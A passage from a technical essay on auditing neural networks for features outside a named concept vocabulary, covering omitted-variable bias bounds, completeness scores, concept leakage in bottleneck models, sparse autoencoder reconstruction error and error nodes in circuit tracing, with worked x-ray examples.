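where *c* measures a named sign, such as cloudiness in the lungs, and *u* measures an unnamed feature, such as a faint grain. Both have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.6. An auditor who can measure only *c* fits a straight line to the scores. When *c* rises by 1, *u* rises by 0.6 on average, so the slope of the line is 0.2 + 1.0 × 0.6 = 0.8. The auditor reports that the network responds to cloudiness four times as strongly as it really does. Three quarters of the apparent effect belongs to *u*.

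The bias is the omitted variable's effect on the score (1.0) multiplied by how much the omitted variable changes when the measured variable rises by one unit (0.6). Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, call this "impact times its imbalance". An auditor could try different values for the two numbers, but both depend on the units of *u*. If the auditor measures the grain in units half as large, its impact halves and its imbalance doubles. A feature that nobody can describe has no natural units, so it is hard to judge which values are plausible.

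### Bias from two shares of variance

Cinelli and Hazlett solved the problem of units by rewriting the formula in terms of shares of variance. Let *R_f* be the share of the variation in the score, after accounting for all the named concepts, that *u* explains. Let *R_c* be the share of the variation in *c*, after accounting for the other named concepts, that *u* explains. Then

|bias| = √(*R_f* × *R_c* / (1 − *R_c*)) × *s_f* / *s_c*,

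where *s_f* and *s_c* are the standard deviations of those leftover parts of the score and of *c*. The auditor can calculate *s_f* and *s_c* from the data, so only the two shares are unknown.

In the example, *u* explains everything about the score that *c* doesn't, so *R_f* = 1. It explains 0.6² = 36% of the variance of *c*, so *R_c* = 0.36. The leftover part of the score has a standard deviation of 0.8, and *s_c* is 1 because there are no other named concepts. The bias is √(0.36/0.64) × 0.8 = 0.6, as before. The formula gives only the size of the bias, so even an auditor who knew both shares could conclude only that the true effect was either 0.2 or 1.4. A network with the rule *f* = 1.4*c* − 1.0*u* would produce the same slope and leftover variation.

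The formula also covers several omitted variables at once, including ones that act non-linearly. Cinelli and Hazlett show that a group of variables can't cause more bias than a single variable that explains the same two shares, so an auditor doesn't have to know how many unnamed features there are.

To summarise how easily an omitted variable could overturn a result, Cinelli and Hazlett propose the robustness value. If an omitted variable explains less than this share of both leftover variances, it can't reduce the estimated effect to zero. Let *R* be the share of the score's variance that *c* explains after the other named concepts have explained what they can, and let *k* = *R*/(1 − *R*). The robustness value is

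½(√(*k*² + 4*k*) − *k*).

In the x-ray example, *c* alone explains half the variance of the score, so *k* = 1 and the robustness value is 0.62.

Cinelli and Hazlett's example is a survey of refugees from Darfur, in western Sudan. People injured in attacks on their villages scored 0.097 higher on a 0-to-1 index of support for peace. The robustness value is 13.9%, or 7.6% for the result to lose statistical significance at the 5% level. They also report a more pessimistic figure: an omitted variable that explained all the leftover variation in attitudes would need to explain only 2.2% of the leftover variation in who was injured to eliminate the estimated effect. This figure always equals *R*, the share of the outcome's leftover variance that the exposure explains.

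The pessimistic figure, *R*, is the right one for a network because the score depends only on the input, so the omitted features of the input together explain everything about the score that the named concepts can't. In the x-ray example, the auditor should therefore use *R*, which is 50%, instead of the robustness value of 62%. The network must respond positively to cloudiness if the omitted features explain less than half the variance of *c*, but its response could be zero or negative if they explain more.

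### Comparing the unknown with the known

A robustness value of 13.9% is reassuring only if no omitted variable is likely to be that strong. Cinelli and Hazlett compare the omitted variable with a person's sex, which the survey measured. The attackers bombed villages indiscriminately but singled out women for sexual violence, so sex was probably the best predictor of injury within a village. An omitted variable as strong as sex would explain about 12% of the leftover variation in attitudes and 1% of that in injury. It would reduce the estimate from 0.097 to about 0.075, and one three times as strong would reduce it to 0.03.

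The conclusion depends heavily on which variable the omitted one is compared with. In the tutorial for their software *sensemakr*, Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett also compare the omitted variable with the village a person came from. A variable a tenth as strong as village would reduce the estimate to 0.02, and one a fifth as strong would make it negative. They argue that even this much confounding is unlikely because village was by far the most important influence on both injury and attitudes. That argument depends on knowing how the attacks took place.

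The comparison also has to correct for how omitting a variable distorts the apparent strength of the measured confounder. Cinelli and colleagues simulated an exposure with no effect on the outcome and two equally strong, unrelated confounders. With one confounder omitted, the estimated effect was 0.5. If an investigator correctly assumes that the missing confounder is as strong as the measured one, but uses the measured one's distorted strength, the corrected effect is 0.31 instead of zero. The measured confounder appears to explain only 10% of the leftover variation in the outcome, while the correct share for the missing confounder is 33%. The formal version of the comparison recovers the correct share.

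An auditor could again use the type of scanner as a benchmark, but would have little basis for saying that no unnamed feature is stronger, because training favours any pattern that predicts the labels. That claim was easier to defend in Darfur, where the attackers had limited means of choosing their victims.

In *Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding via Effect Extrapolation*, Loh and Vansteelandt (2021) propose a method that doesn't require a benchmark. They remove the measured variables from the analysis one at a time, starting with the one that matters least, and record how the estimate changes. They then extend this curve in the other direction to predict the estimate they would get if they could adjust for more variables than they have. In data from a randomised trial of an AIDS treatment, the estimate hardly changed whichever variables they included, as it should when treatment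 is random.

The extrapolation assumes that every confounder had some chance of being recorded. This is plausible for a chest drain that nobody thought to label, but an auditor can't assume it for a feature that no available concept can express. The estimate might stay stable as the auditor adds dozens of clinical signs and still be wrong because none of them is related to the grain.

### Bounds without a linear model

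The formula for the two shares applies to linear regression, but a network may respond to cloudiness only above some threshold, or only in older patients. *Long Story Short* (Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues, 2021) extends the bound to effects estimated with flexible machine-learning models. It compares a "short" analysis, which uses only the measured variables, with the "long" analysis the investigator would run if no variables were missing.

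Each analysis has two parts. One predicts the outcome, and the other assigns each case a weight, so that the weighted average of the outcomes equals the effect. If the exposure is either present or absent, the weights depend on how surprising it is. Suppose that 20% of x-rays with a given set of measured features show a certain sign. An x-ray that has those features and the sign gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, and one that has the features but lacks the sign gets −1/0.8 = −1.25. Leaving out a variable causes errors in both the predictions and the weights, and the bias is the average product of the two errors. Chernozhukov and colleagues write its size as

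|bias| = |*ρ*| × *C_Y* × *C_D* × *S*.

*S* can be estimated from the data. *C_Y*² is the share of the leftover variation in the outcome that the omitted variables explain, which is *R_f* in the earlier notation. *C_D* measures how much the omitted variables would change the weights, and in the simplest case *C_D*² = *R_c*/(1 − *R_c*). The last term, *ρ*, is the correlation between the two errors. An omitted variable can make both *C_Y* and *C_D* large and still cause no bias if the errors are uncorrelated. For example, if the exposure is the square of a normally distributed *u* with mean zero and the outcome depends on *u* itself, positive and negative values of *u* cancel out.

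An investigator who knows nothing about *ρ* or *C_Y* can set both to 1, their largest possible value, and then has to judge only *C_D*. *S* is smaller when the measured variables explain more of the outcome, because there is less left for an omitted variable to influence. It is larger when they explain more of the exposure, because the estimate then depends on the few differences in exposure that remain.

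Chernozhukov and colleagues applied the method to 401(k) plans, the retirement savings plans that some American employers offer. Eligible people had $19,559 more in net financial assets than ineligible people. Adjusting for income, age and other variables reduced the difference to about $9,000. But employers that offer these plans may also contribute to them, and the data didn't describe the employers. From the usual size of such contributions, the researchers estimated that the missing information might explain 4% of the remaining variation in assets and 3% of the remaining variation in eligibility. The bias could then be as large as $4,196, which would leave a positive effect even after allowing for sampling error. They could make this calculation because they knew what was missing and roughly how much money was involved.

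### Isolated effects in text

Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2025), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, adapted the bound to text, where an attribute rarely varies on its own. Funny film scripts, for instance, also tend to be optimistic, so viewers who prefer them may be responding to the optimism. The isolated effect of humour is the average difference in response between scripts with and without it when everything else has the same distribution in both groups.

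Estimating this effect requires a numerical description of everything else, such as counts of words in various categories or an embedding, the long list of numbers with which a language model represents a passage. Lin and colleagues use two measures to judge a description:

- **Fidelity, *σ*²,** is the average squared error when a model predicts the response from the attribute and the description.
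- **Overlap, *ν*²,** is the average squared weight. It is large when the description almost reveals whether the attribute is present.

Lower is better for both. The bound on the bias is

|bias|² ≤ *σ*²*ν*²*C_Y*²*C_D*²,

where *C_Y* and *C_D* now measure the strength of whatever the description leaves out. Lin and colleagues define their own robustness value as the size of the estimated effect divided by *σν*. The sign of the effect is safe as long as *C_Y* × *C_D* is smaller than this value. It isn't a percentage and can be greater than 1, so it is not comparable with Cinelli and Hazlett's. In the x-ray example, where *σ* is 0.8 and *ν* is 1, it is 0.8/0.8 = 1, whereas theirs is 0.62.

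They tested the method on Amazon reviews with an artificial outcome, so they knew the right answer. They took ten word categories from a standard dictionary, such as internet slang, and calculated each review's number of "helpful" votes from those categories plus random noise. They then estimated the effect of one category at a time, using two to nine of the others to describe the rest of the review. As they added categories, the estimates moved closer to the truth. Overlap got worse, but fidelity improved enough to outweigh this, so the robustness value rose.

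This confirms that the method works when a vocabulary is nearly complete. With nine other categories included, noise was the only missing influence on the outcome. The researchers also chose every omitted variable from the named categories, so the experiment can't show how accurate an estimate would be if part of the outcome depended on something outside the vocabulary.

The second test used Reddit posts by people taking one of two weight-loss drugs, semaglutide or tirzepatide. The outcome was whether the writer had lost more than 5% of their starting weight, and a clinical trial supplied the true difference between the drugs. Lin and colleagues compared descriptions ranging from simple word counts to large embeddings. Most gave an estimate in the right direction, but every 95% confidence interval included both the true effect and zero.

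A large embedding from the MPNet model had far worse overlap than any other description, plausibly because the posts mention the drugs, so a detailed description of a post can reveal which drug the writer took. Compressing the embedding to 200 numbers improved the overlap and moved the estimate into the trial's confidence interval. For some other descriptions, the estimate of *ν*² was negative, which is impossible for an average of squares. Lin and colleagues attribute this to noise.

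They deleted the categories for movement, science, exercise and healing, one at a time, from one of their best descriptions to judge how strong an omitted variable might be. None of these losses was large enough to reverse the estimate. Hiding the drug names, body weights and words such as "gain" and "loss" in the posts removed much more information, but the lower bound on the estimate stayed positive. They conclude that the estimate is robust, though noisy.

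"Robust" here refers only to bias. The confidence interval includes zero, so sampling error alone could account for the result. The comparison may also have the problem Cinelli and Hazlett found with informal benchmarks, because the apparent strength of each deleted category depends on what was already missing from the description. The deleted categories are also a poor guide to the strength of something unnamed, since they all have names.

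### When the reader is a network

In this work, the outcome is a person's response or experience. Two people can respond differently to the same text, so some of *σ*² comes from differences between readers. Lin and colleagues also need texts to be assigned to readers at random to rule out influences from outside the text. If the outcome is instead the score a network gives to a text or an image, nothing outside the input can affect it. The network also gives the same input the same score, provided the auditor records its raw score or probability rather than a randomly sampled answer.

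All the variation that the named concepts can't explain must therefore come from other properties of the input, so *C_Y* is exactly 1. An epidemiologist would have to guess *C_Y*, because some of the leftover variation in a disease is chance or comes from causes unrelated to the exposure. The auditor can also measure how much leftover variation there is, but this measurement, *σ*², includes any errors in the auditor's own model. If a network responds to cloudiness only in older patients and the auditor's model doesn't allow for this, some of the leftover variation will come from cloudiness and age, which are both named concepts.

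The remaining term, *C_D*, depends on how well the omitted features predict the named concept. These features are somewhere in the input, so the auditor can try to measure this too, for example by covering the lungs in every x-ray and training a second network to predict cloudiness from what remains. If the second network can explain 36% of the variance, the bound gives the right range even if no one has identified the grain. The following figures use the slope of 0.8 from the x-ray example.

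| Variance of *c* that the rest of the image explains | Largest possible bias | Range for the true effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.27 | 0.53 to 1.07 |
| 36% | 0.60 | 0.20 to 1.40 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0 to 1.60 |
| 90% | 2.40 | −1.60 to 3.20 |
| 99% | 7.96 | −7.16 to 8.76 |

This version of the bound doesn't require guessing how strong an unknown feature is, but it has practical weaknesses. A better second network might explain more of the variance, so the measured share is a minimum. Covering the lungs hides any unnamed feature inside them. The rest of the image may also predict cloudiness through features that the audited network ignores, which would make the range much wider than necessary.

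### Why a fuller description can make things worse

The lower rows of the table point to a deeper difficulty. The network's score and the named concept are both fixed functions of the input, so a description of the rest of the input that is detailed enough to account for the whole score is likely to reveal whether the concept is present. Lin and colleagues call this the fidelity-overlap trade-off. Suppose that a concept appears to raise a network's score by 0.3, that an auditor tries increasingly detailed descriptions of the rest of the input, and, for simplicity, that each description predicts the concept's presence or absence equally well for every input.

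| Description of the rest | Certainty about the concept | *σ* | *ν* | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few named concepts | 50% | 0.20 | 2.0 | 0.75 |
| A small embedding | 90% | 0.12 | 3.3 | 0.75 |
| A large embedding | 99% | 0.08 | 10.1 | 0.37 |
| Every pixel | 100% | 0 | infinite | undefined |

The large embedding explains the score best but gives the least trustworthy estimate. When it predicts the concept with 99% certainty, the estimate depends heavily on the 1% of inputs where the concept is unexpectedly present or absent, each weighted by about 100. With every pixel included, no such inputs remain, because identical images contain the same concepts.

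Lin and colleagues consider overlap a reasonable assumption in practice because no description of a text is exhaustive. But the same incompleteness makes the bound necessary, because whatever a description leaves out could cause bias. More data would reduce the sampling error but not this possible bias.

An auditor can avoid the trade-off by describing only the features that the network uses. In the x-ray example, adding *u* to the regression would give the correct effect of 0.2 and explain the score completely, and *c* and *u* would still differ in plenty of images. But this requires a measurement of *u*. An auditor who can't name *u* has to include everything that might contain it, which is likely to include *c* as well.

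The audited network's own internal state is unsuitable as the description, even though it contains everything the network uses and its final layer would predict the score perfectly. Cloudiness affects the score by changing that layer, so holding the layer constant would also remove the effect the auditor wants to measure. The regression would find no effect of cloudiness even if the network relied only on cloudiness.

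Overlap can also look good because a description misses an important difference. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, studied how well GPT-4.1 solved competition mathematics problems that other researchers had altered. Some alterations changed only details such as the numbers, while others changed the logic. Lin and colleagues predicted the model's performance on the altered problems from its performance on the originals, adjusting for the differences captured by a given description of the text. The predictions were too optimistic, especially for problems with altered logic. Most of the simpler descriptions showed almost perfect overlap between these problems and the originals, apparently because they didn't capture the change in logic. An audit vocabulary that contains nothing related to a shortcut could show equally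 good overlap.

In the same study, the researchers knew how the model had really performed, so they could work backwards to find how strong the omitted variables must have been. An auditor can do this too if they can edit the concept reliably. Suppose that adding cloudiness alone to x-rays raises the score by 0.2 per unit, but the regression gave 0.8. The gap of 0.6 must come from features that accompany cloudiness in the data. Since *s_f* is 0.8, *C_D* must be at least 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, so the omitted features explain at least 36% of the variation in cloudiness. The auditor has then detected an unnamed influence and put a minimum on its link with the concept. However, an edit that also altered the grain would hide some or all of the gap.

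The bound and the comparison with edits, like the E-value, can't detect an unnamed feature that is unrelated to every named concept. If the correlation between *c* and *u* were zero, the regression and the edits would both give the correct effect of 0.2, yet *u* would account for 96% of the variance of the score. The only sign of *u* would be the large *σ*², which is the basis of completeness scores for the vocabulary as a whole.

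## Measuring what named concepts leave out inside a network

An auditor can use all the named concepts together to predict a network's output or internal state, then measure the part the concepts don't explain. Even an unnamed feature that is unrelated to every named concept adds to this unexplained part.

### Completeness scores

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, turned this idea into a completeness score. They divide a trained network at one layer. The first part converts an input into activations, and the second part converts the activations into an answer. As in TCAV, each concept is a direction in the space of activations. The calculation has four steps:

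1. Measure how strongly the activations for each part of the input point in each concept's direction, and set low values to zero.
2. Train a small network to rebuild the full activations from these concept scores alone.
3. Run the rebuilt activations through the unchanged second part of the original network.
4. Compare the accuracy of the resulting answers with the original network's accuracy:

completeness = (accuracy from concepts − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the network − accuracy of guessing).

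Yeh and colleagues tested a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy. They searched for directions that would give a high score and found four that together reached 0.97. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, so the four directions supported an accuracy of about 0.5 + 0.97 × 0.4 = 88.8%. Yeh and colleagues also added five phrases typical of one direction, such as "wasting my time with a comment", to the end of every test review. The network's average output fell from 0.516 to 0.103, so it did respond to such phrases.

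Not all of the four directions have clear names. For one, the most frequent words in its typical phrases included "movies", "like" and "see", and Yeh and colleagues could say only that it seemed to concern the plot. Such a direction still counts towards the completeness score, so an auditor who wants to find out what a vocabulary leaves out should calculate the score using only directions for named concepts.

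Because the score compares accuracies, it can also be high when the two models often disagree. The film network misclassified about 10% of reviews and the rebuilt version about 11%. If they never misclassified the same review, they would disagree on about a fifth of all reviews, even with a completeness of 0.97.

*An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) avoids this problem by scoring concepts on how well they predict the network's own answers. For a single yes-or-no concept, this means splitting the inputs by the concept and guessing the network's more common answer in each group. But this version can miss strong influences. The earlier network flagged 30% of x-rays with a cloudy patch and 10% of those without one, so the more common answer in both groups is "not flagged". With equal numbers in each group, the guesses are right 80% of the time, the same as if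 the auditor ignored the patch. The auditor could miss an unnamed feature in the same way, so it is better to predict the network's raw scores.

A low completeness score also doesn't show how many concepts are missing, because features can matter only in combination. Yeh and colleagues imagine a network whose answer depends on whether an odd number of independent features is present. An auditor who knows all but one of the features can only guess the answer, so one missing concept reduces completeness from 1 to 0.

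### Leakage through concept scores

A completeness score can also be too high, because the score for one concept may carry information about more than that concept. Researchers call this leakage and have studied it mainly in concept bottleneck models. These networks predict a score for each named concept, then predict the final answer from those scores alone, so in principle only the named concepts can influence the answer.

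Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a bottleneck model to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones using only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true value of both concepts was always "no" and gave no information about whether a digit was odd or even. The model was still 69% accurate, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The concept scores were probabilities, and a 9, for instance, may look slightly more like a 4 than a 0 does. The second half of the model, which predicted odd or even from the scores, had learned to use these small differences. The researchers had trained the first half, which produced the scores, without odd or even labels, so the leak didn't depend on training the two halves together.

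In another experiment, they gave the bottleneck concepts for only two of three independent features. The correct answer was "yes" if at least two of the three were present, so the third feature decided the answer whenever the other two differed. The true values of the two named features therefore predict the answer with an AUC of only 0.875. The bottleneck reached 0.999 because it had learned to encode the third feature in the scores for the other two. Each of those scores predicted the third feature with an AUC of about 0.75, but the explanation would have shown only the two named concepts.

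*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as the information the scores add about the answer once the concepts' true values are known. In this example, the true values leave one bit of uncertainty about the answer in half of the cases and none in the rest, or half a bit on average. The scores supply nearly all of that missing half bit.

Rounding each score to yes or no removes many of these traces. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), models with uninformative concepts were highly accurate with continuous scores but only about 50% accurate with rounded ones. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts can capture a surprising amount about simple images, so rounding isn't a complete solution. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations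 for Neural Networks*, likewise point out that a random direction in a network's activations carries predictive information. An auditor should therefore calculate completeness again with the same number of random concepts, and credit the vocabulary only with the difference between the two results.

Leakage can also serve as a warning. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest that if continuous scores predict the answer better than yes-or-no values do, the vocabulary may need new or finer concepts. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a test that works like a negative control. It starts with the concepts whose true values are least related to the answer, and compares how well the answer can be predicted from those values and from the predicted scores. If the predicted scores do much better, they must carry information about the answer beyond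 the concepts themselves.

The information that named concepts leave out may be legitimate. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which the concepts don't express. If the model learns to encode spread in its score for grade, a doctor who corrects the grade will unknowingly change the information about spread too.

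Parisini and colleagues also define a leakage score, which measures how much more information a predicted concept carries about the answer than its true value does. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a standard bottleneck scored 0.052, and a model that represents each concept with a long list of numbers scored 0.098. A design called ECBM scored 0.002 because it predicted the answer from the image, bypassing its concepts. A low leakage score is therefore reassuring only if the model's answer depends on its predicted concepts.

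*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is desirable because real concept vocabularies are almost always incomplete. One model in the paper identified bird species using 22 named concepts and 500 other numbers with no assigned meaning. It was 73.3% accurate, compared with 47.6% for a strict bottleneck with the same 22 concepts. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well, with AUCs of 0.937 and 0.939, so concept accuracy did not reveal that the first model used much more than its concepts.

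Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same in the leaky and strict models, about as many as in two strict bottlenecks trained from different random starting points. He concludes that the leaky model uses concepts much as the strict one does. But 500 small weights can together have more effect than five large ones, and the extra 26 points of accuracy must have come from information outside the strict bottleneck's concept scores. He accepts that leakage could allow shortcuts but treats this as a general problem of neural networks, although it is the main problem for an auditor.

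Still, because the unnamed information is kept in a separate place, an auditor could replace its 500 numbers with their averages and count how many answers change. This would measure how much the model relies on those numbers, although the 22 concept scores might also carry unnamed information.

### Concept labels distorted by context

Labels supplied by people can also contain unwanted information. In *Debiasing Concept-Based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, Bahadori and Heckerman (2020) examined bird photographs covering 200 species and 312 concepts. An annotator marked one pelagic cormorant as definitely having a green back, apparently because of reflections and the colour of the image, although the species rarely gets this label. The photograph's context is a confounder because it affects both the image and the concept label.

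Their correction uses an instrumental variable, which is related to the variable of interest but not to the confounder. For the birds, the instrument is the species:

1. Replace the concept labels of each photograph with the average labels for its species.
2. Train a network to predict these averages from the photograph.
3. Predict the species from the network's predictions.

Averaging cancels the effects of lighting if lighting is unrelated to the species. For the cormorant's green back, the correction lowered the value from 1.0 to 0.11, close to the species average of 0.12. The correct species was among the model's top five guesses 49.3% of the time, up from 39.5%. Bahadori and Heckerman also describe how to measure how incomplete the concepts are. They fit an unrestricted network to whatever the concepts leave unexplained and measure the gain in accuracy.

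The correction is poorly suited to finding shortcuts, because a shortcut is by definition related to the answer. If people usually photograph a species in green light, that species' average for "green back" will be too high, and the correction will keep the error.

It can also make the remainder too small. Each species has its own set of averages, so any pattern that identifies the species helps the network predict those averages. An unnamed shortcut could therefore pass through the concept scores and count as explained. The gain in accuracy is also weak evidence of better explanations, because the researchers computed the new concept labels from the correct answers.

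### Removing the named concepts

An auditor can remove the named concepts from a network's internal state, instead of keeping only those concepts, and test how well the remainder predicts the network's output. The simplest method is to predict each activation from the concept labels with linear regression and subtract the prediction. The remaining activations don't correlate with any named concept. The auditor then trains a new model to predict the network's original scores from them.

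In the earlier x-ray example, the network follows the rule *f* = 0.2*c* + 1.0*u*, where *c* is cloudiness, *u* is an unnamed grain, and their correlation is 0.6. Removing *c* leaves *u* − 0.6*c*, the part of the grain that cloudiness can't predict. That part explains half of the variance in the score, so the network must be using something besides a linear effect of cloudiness.

Linear subtraction can leave nonlinear traces of a named concept, as it did with race in the chest x-ray models. An auditor could mistake such a trace for an unnamed feature, so they should check whether a flexible classifier can still recover the named concepts after the subtraction. An auditor who runs the original network on altered activations, instead of training a new model, should also delete random directions for comparison, as in the BERT experiment.

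A test that keeps only the named concepts and a test that removes them can give opposite answers. Suppose a network outputs "yes" when exactly one of cloudiness (*c*), a named concept, and grain (*u*), an unnamed feature, is present. Each is present half the time, independently of the other. Cloudiness alone doesn't help predict the output, so completeness is zero and the whole output seems unexplained. But if the auditor removes cloudiness at an early layer, before the network has combined the two features, grain alone doesn't help predict the output either, so no unnamed feature seems to matter. Running both tests would reveal the contradiction and suggest that the network uses a combination of the two features.

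### Sparse autoencoders and their error

Language models handle far too many concepts to list by hand. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a dictionary of directions in the space of the model's activations. For each word or word fragment, it takes the activations *x* at one layer and computes a much longer list of numbers, one for each direction in the dictionary. It sets most of these numbers to zero, for example by keeping only the 50 largest. It then multiplies each remaining direction by its number and adds the results to approximate *x*. Training makes the approximation as close as possible while keeping the number of active directions small. The difference between *x* and the approximation is the error.

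An autoencoder's entries count as named concepts only once they have descriptions, so the unexplained remainder is the error plus any entries that nobody can describe. Some familiar concepts may also have no entry. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) recounts that Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but researchers found entries for only about 60% of them in a dictionary of 34 million entries.

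In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the error sparse autoencoders make when reconstructing activations from Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 models. If this error were random noise, the activations should not predict it. A linear formula fitted to predict the error from the original activations explained between 15% and 72% of its variance on new activations, depending on the autoencoder. Similar formulas usually explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's size.

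As dictionaries grow, the total error shrinks towards a level above zero. In the middle layers, the part that the linear formula can't predict stays roughly constant, as long as the number of active entries is the same. Engels and colleagues used these two trends to divide the error into three parts:

| Part of the error | Linearly predictable? | Effect of a larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Absent features | Yes | Shrinks as the dictionary learns more entries |
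| Linear error | Yes | Remains even in very large dictionaries |
| Nonlinear error | No | Stays roughly constant |

In one autoencoder with about 16,000 entries, absent features and linear error together were about as large as nonlinear error. In larger dictionaries, nonlinear error makes up a larger share of the total because the rest of the error is smaller. The division between absent features and linear error is less certain because it depends on the trends continuing for dictionaries that nobody has trained.

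To measure how the autoencoder's error affects the model, Engels and colleagues replaced the model's activations with the autoencoder's approximation, which made the model worse at predicting the next word. Adding back either the linearly predictable part of the error or the nonlinear part recovered some of the lost performance, roughly in proportion to the part's size, although the linearly predictable part may have helped slightly more than expected. Because the nonlinear part also affects the model's predictions, an auditor can't dismiss it as noise.

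The full effect can be large. O'Neill and colleagues cite an experiment in which inserting an autoencoder with 16 million entries into GPT-4 raised its loss to that of a model trained with 10% as much computation.

Larger dictionaries may not solve the problem. Engels and colleagues trained one autoencoder on the nonlinear part of the error and another on the linearly predictable part. The autoencoder trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the other, and its entries were about five percentage points less interpretable. These modest differences suggest that the nonlinear error contains fewer features that a dictionary could learn. A better method of choosing which entries to activate reduced the total error slightly but hardly changed the nonlinear part.

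O'Neill and colleagues repeated the analysis with autoencoders trained only on medical text, about 195,000 examples that were mostly exam questions. These explained about 15% to 20% more of the variance than general-purpose autoencoders for the same Gemma 2 models. The remaining error was smaller but more purely nonlinear. They conclude that autoencoders of reasonable size can learn all the features needed for a field like medicine. That goes further than their results, because the dictionary still can't express the remaining error.

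Their approach could also make shortcuts harder to find. They put all the examples into the same format so that the dictionary would not use entries on the structure of the text. They also fault the general-purpose autoencoder because many of its entries responded to ordinary words, such as "often", "get" and "a", rather than to medical ideas. But a model's shortcut may well rely on format or an ordinary word, like the "nobody" that predicted contradictions in the SNLI collection.

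An autoencoder can omit a rare shortcut while barely raising the average loss. Suppose a model uses a shortcut in one text out of 1,000, and omitting it raises the loss on that text by 1. The average loss rises by only 0.001. An auditor should therefore calculate the error separately for the kinds of input that matter most, such as questions about drug doses.

### Error nodes in circuit tracing

Researchers now also track this kind of error when they trace how a language model arrives at a particular word. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al., 2025) introduced a replacement model in which a transcoder takes the place of certain blocks of the original network. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts a block's output instead of reconstructing its input. The result is an attribution graph for one prompt, in which lines connect the prompt's words to the transcoder's features,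 and those features to one another and to the possible next words.

Even with the largest transcoder, the replacement agrees with the original model on the most likely next word for only 50% of prompts, according to a summary in Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*. To account for the difference, researchers add error nodes to the graph. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) calculates an error node's effect on a later feature by multiplying the error by the feature's sensitivity to a small change where the error occurs. The open-source program *circuit-tracer* does this for every error node.

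An error node has a known place, such as the tenth layer at the fourth word, and a measurable effect on the output. But nothing in the graph leads into it, so the graph can't show which words of the prompt caused the error or what the error represents.

*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes two scores for how much of a graph the features account for. The replacement score is the share of influence that passes from the prompt to the output through features the researchers have grouped. Suppose 60% of the influence on the output comes from one such feature and 40% from an error node, and half of the influence on the feature comes from another error node. Only 30% of the influence on the output traces back to the prompt, so the replacement score is 0.3. The completeness score, which differs from the one Yeh and colleagues proposed, counts each link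 that starts at a grouped feature, even if an error node lies further back.

A drawn graph can make an explanation look more complete than it is. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* limits its calculations to the 7,500 most influential features, then keeps enough nodes to cover 80% of the total influence. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the method to models that generate images, includes error nodes in its calculations but leaves them out of an illustrated graph. An auditor should find out how much of the influence comes from error nodes before relying on the other nodes' labels.

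### What the size of the remainder proves

Unnamed features can be important even when the remainder is small. Suppose the correlation between cloudiness (*c*) and the grain (*u*) is 0.95, and the network still follows the rule *f* = 0.2*c* + 1.0*u*. When *c* rises by 1, the score rises by 0.2 + 0.95 = 1.15 on average, as explained in the discussion of omitted variable bias. The variance of the score is 0.2² + 1² + 2 × 0.2 × 0.95 = 1.42. Cloudiness alone therefore explains 1.15²/1.42 = 93% of that variance, although the network responds five times as strongly to the grain.

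| Correlation between *c* and *u* | Variance of the score that *c* explains | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 96% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 74% | 26% |
| 0.95 | 93% | 7% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 1% |

The network is the same in every row. The remainder includes only the part of the grain that cloudiness can't predict, so it gives a minimum for the influence of features outside the vocabulary, but no maximum. That minimum holds only if the auditor has allowed for nonlinear effects of the named concepts.

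A sparse autoencoder can mislead in the same way. If an entry labelled "cloudiness" responds to the grain, the explanation may be wrong even when the reconstruction is excellent.

Testing the explanation on images from another source can expose the mistake. Suppose the auditor takes the formula 1.15*c* from the first hospital and applies it at a second hospital, where cloudiness and grain are unrelated. The average squared error there is 0.95² + 1² = 1.90, while the variance of the scores is only 1.04, so the formula does worse than predicting the average score for every image. This test requires concept labels from the second hospital, but no diagnoses. A good result is reassuring only if the two features vary separately there, which the auditor can't check if they can't measure one of them.

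Conversely, a large remainder may be harmless. If a network adds up 100 independent and equally important signs of disease, and the auditor has names for 20 of them, the remainder is 80% even though the network uses no shortcut. Some of the remainder may also come from arbitrary details that the network happened to respond to during training. If the auditor can retrain the network, comparing the remainders of several copies would help separate these quirks from patterns the copies share, but the shared patterns could be shortcuts or legitimate signs.

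The auditor can also calculate the remainder for each image, as the difference between the network's score and the score that the named concepts predict. In the knee x-ray audit, they could check whether this difference predicts which clinic an image came from or whether the patient eats beans. They could also compare the images with the highest and lowest differences. A radiologist might immediately recognise a cause like a chest drain, but if the cause were a pattern too faint to see, the two groups might look much the same, and the auditor would need another way to find out what distinguishes them.

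## Attempts to widen the vocabulary

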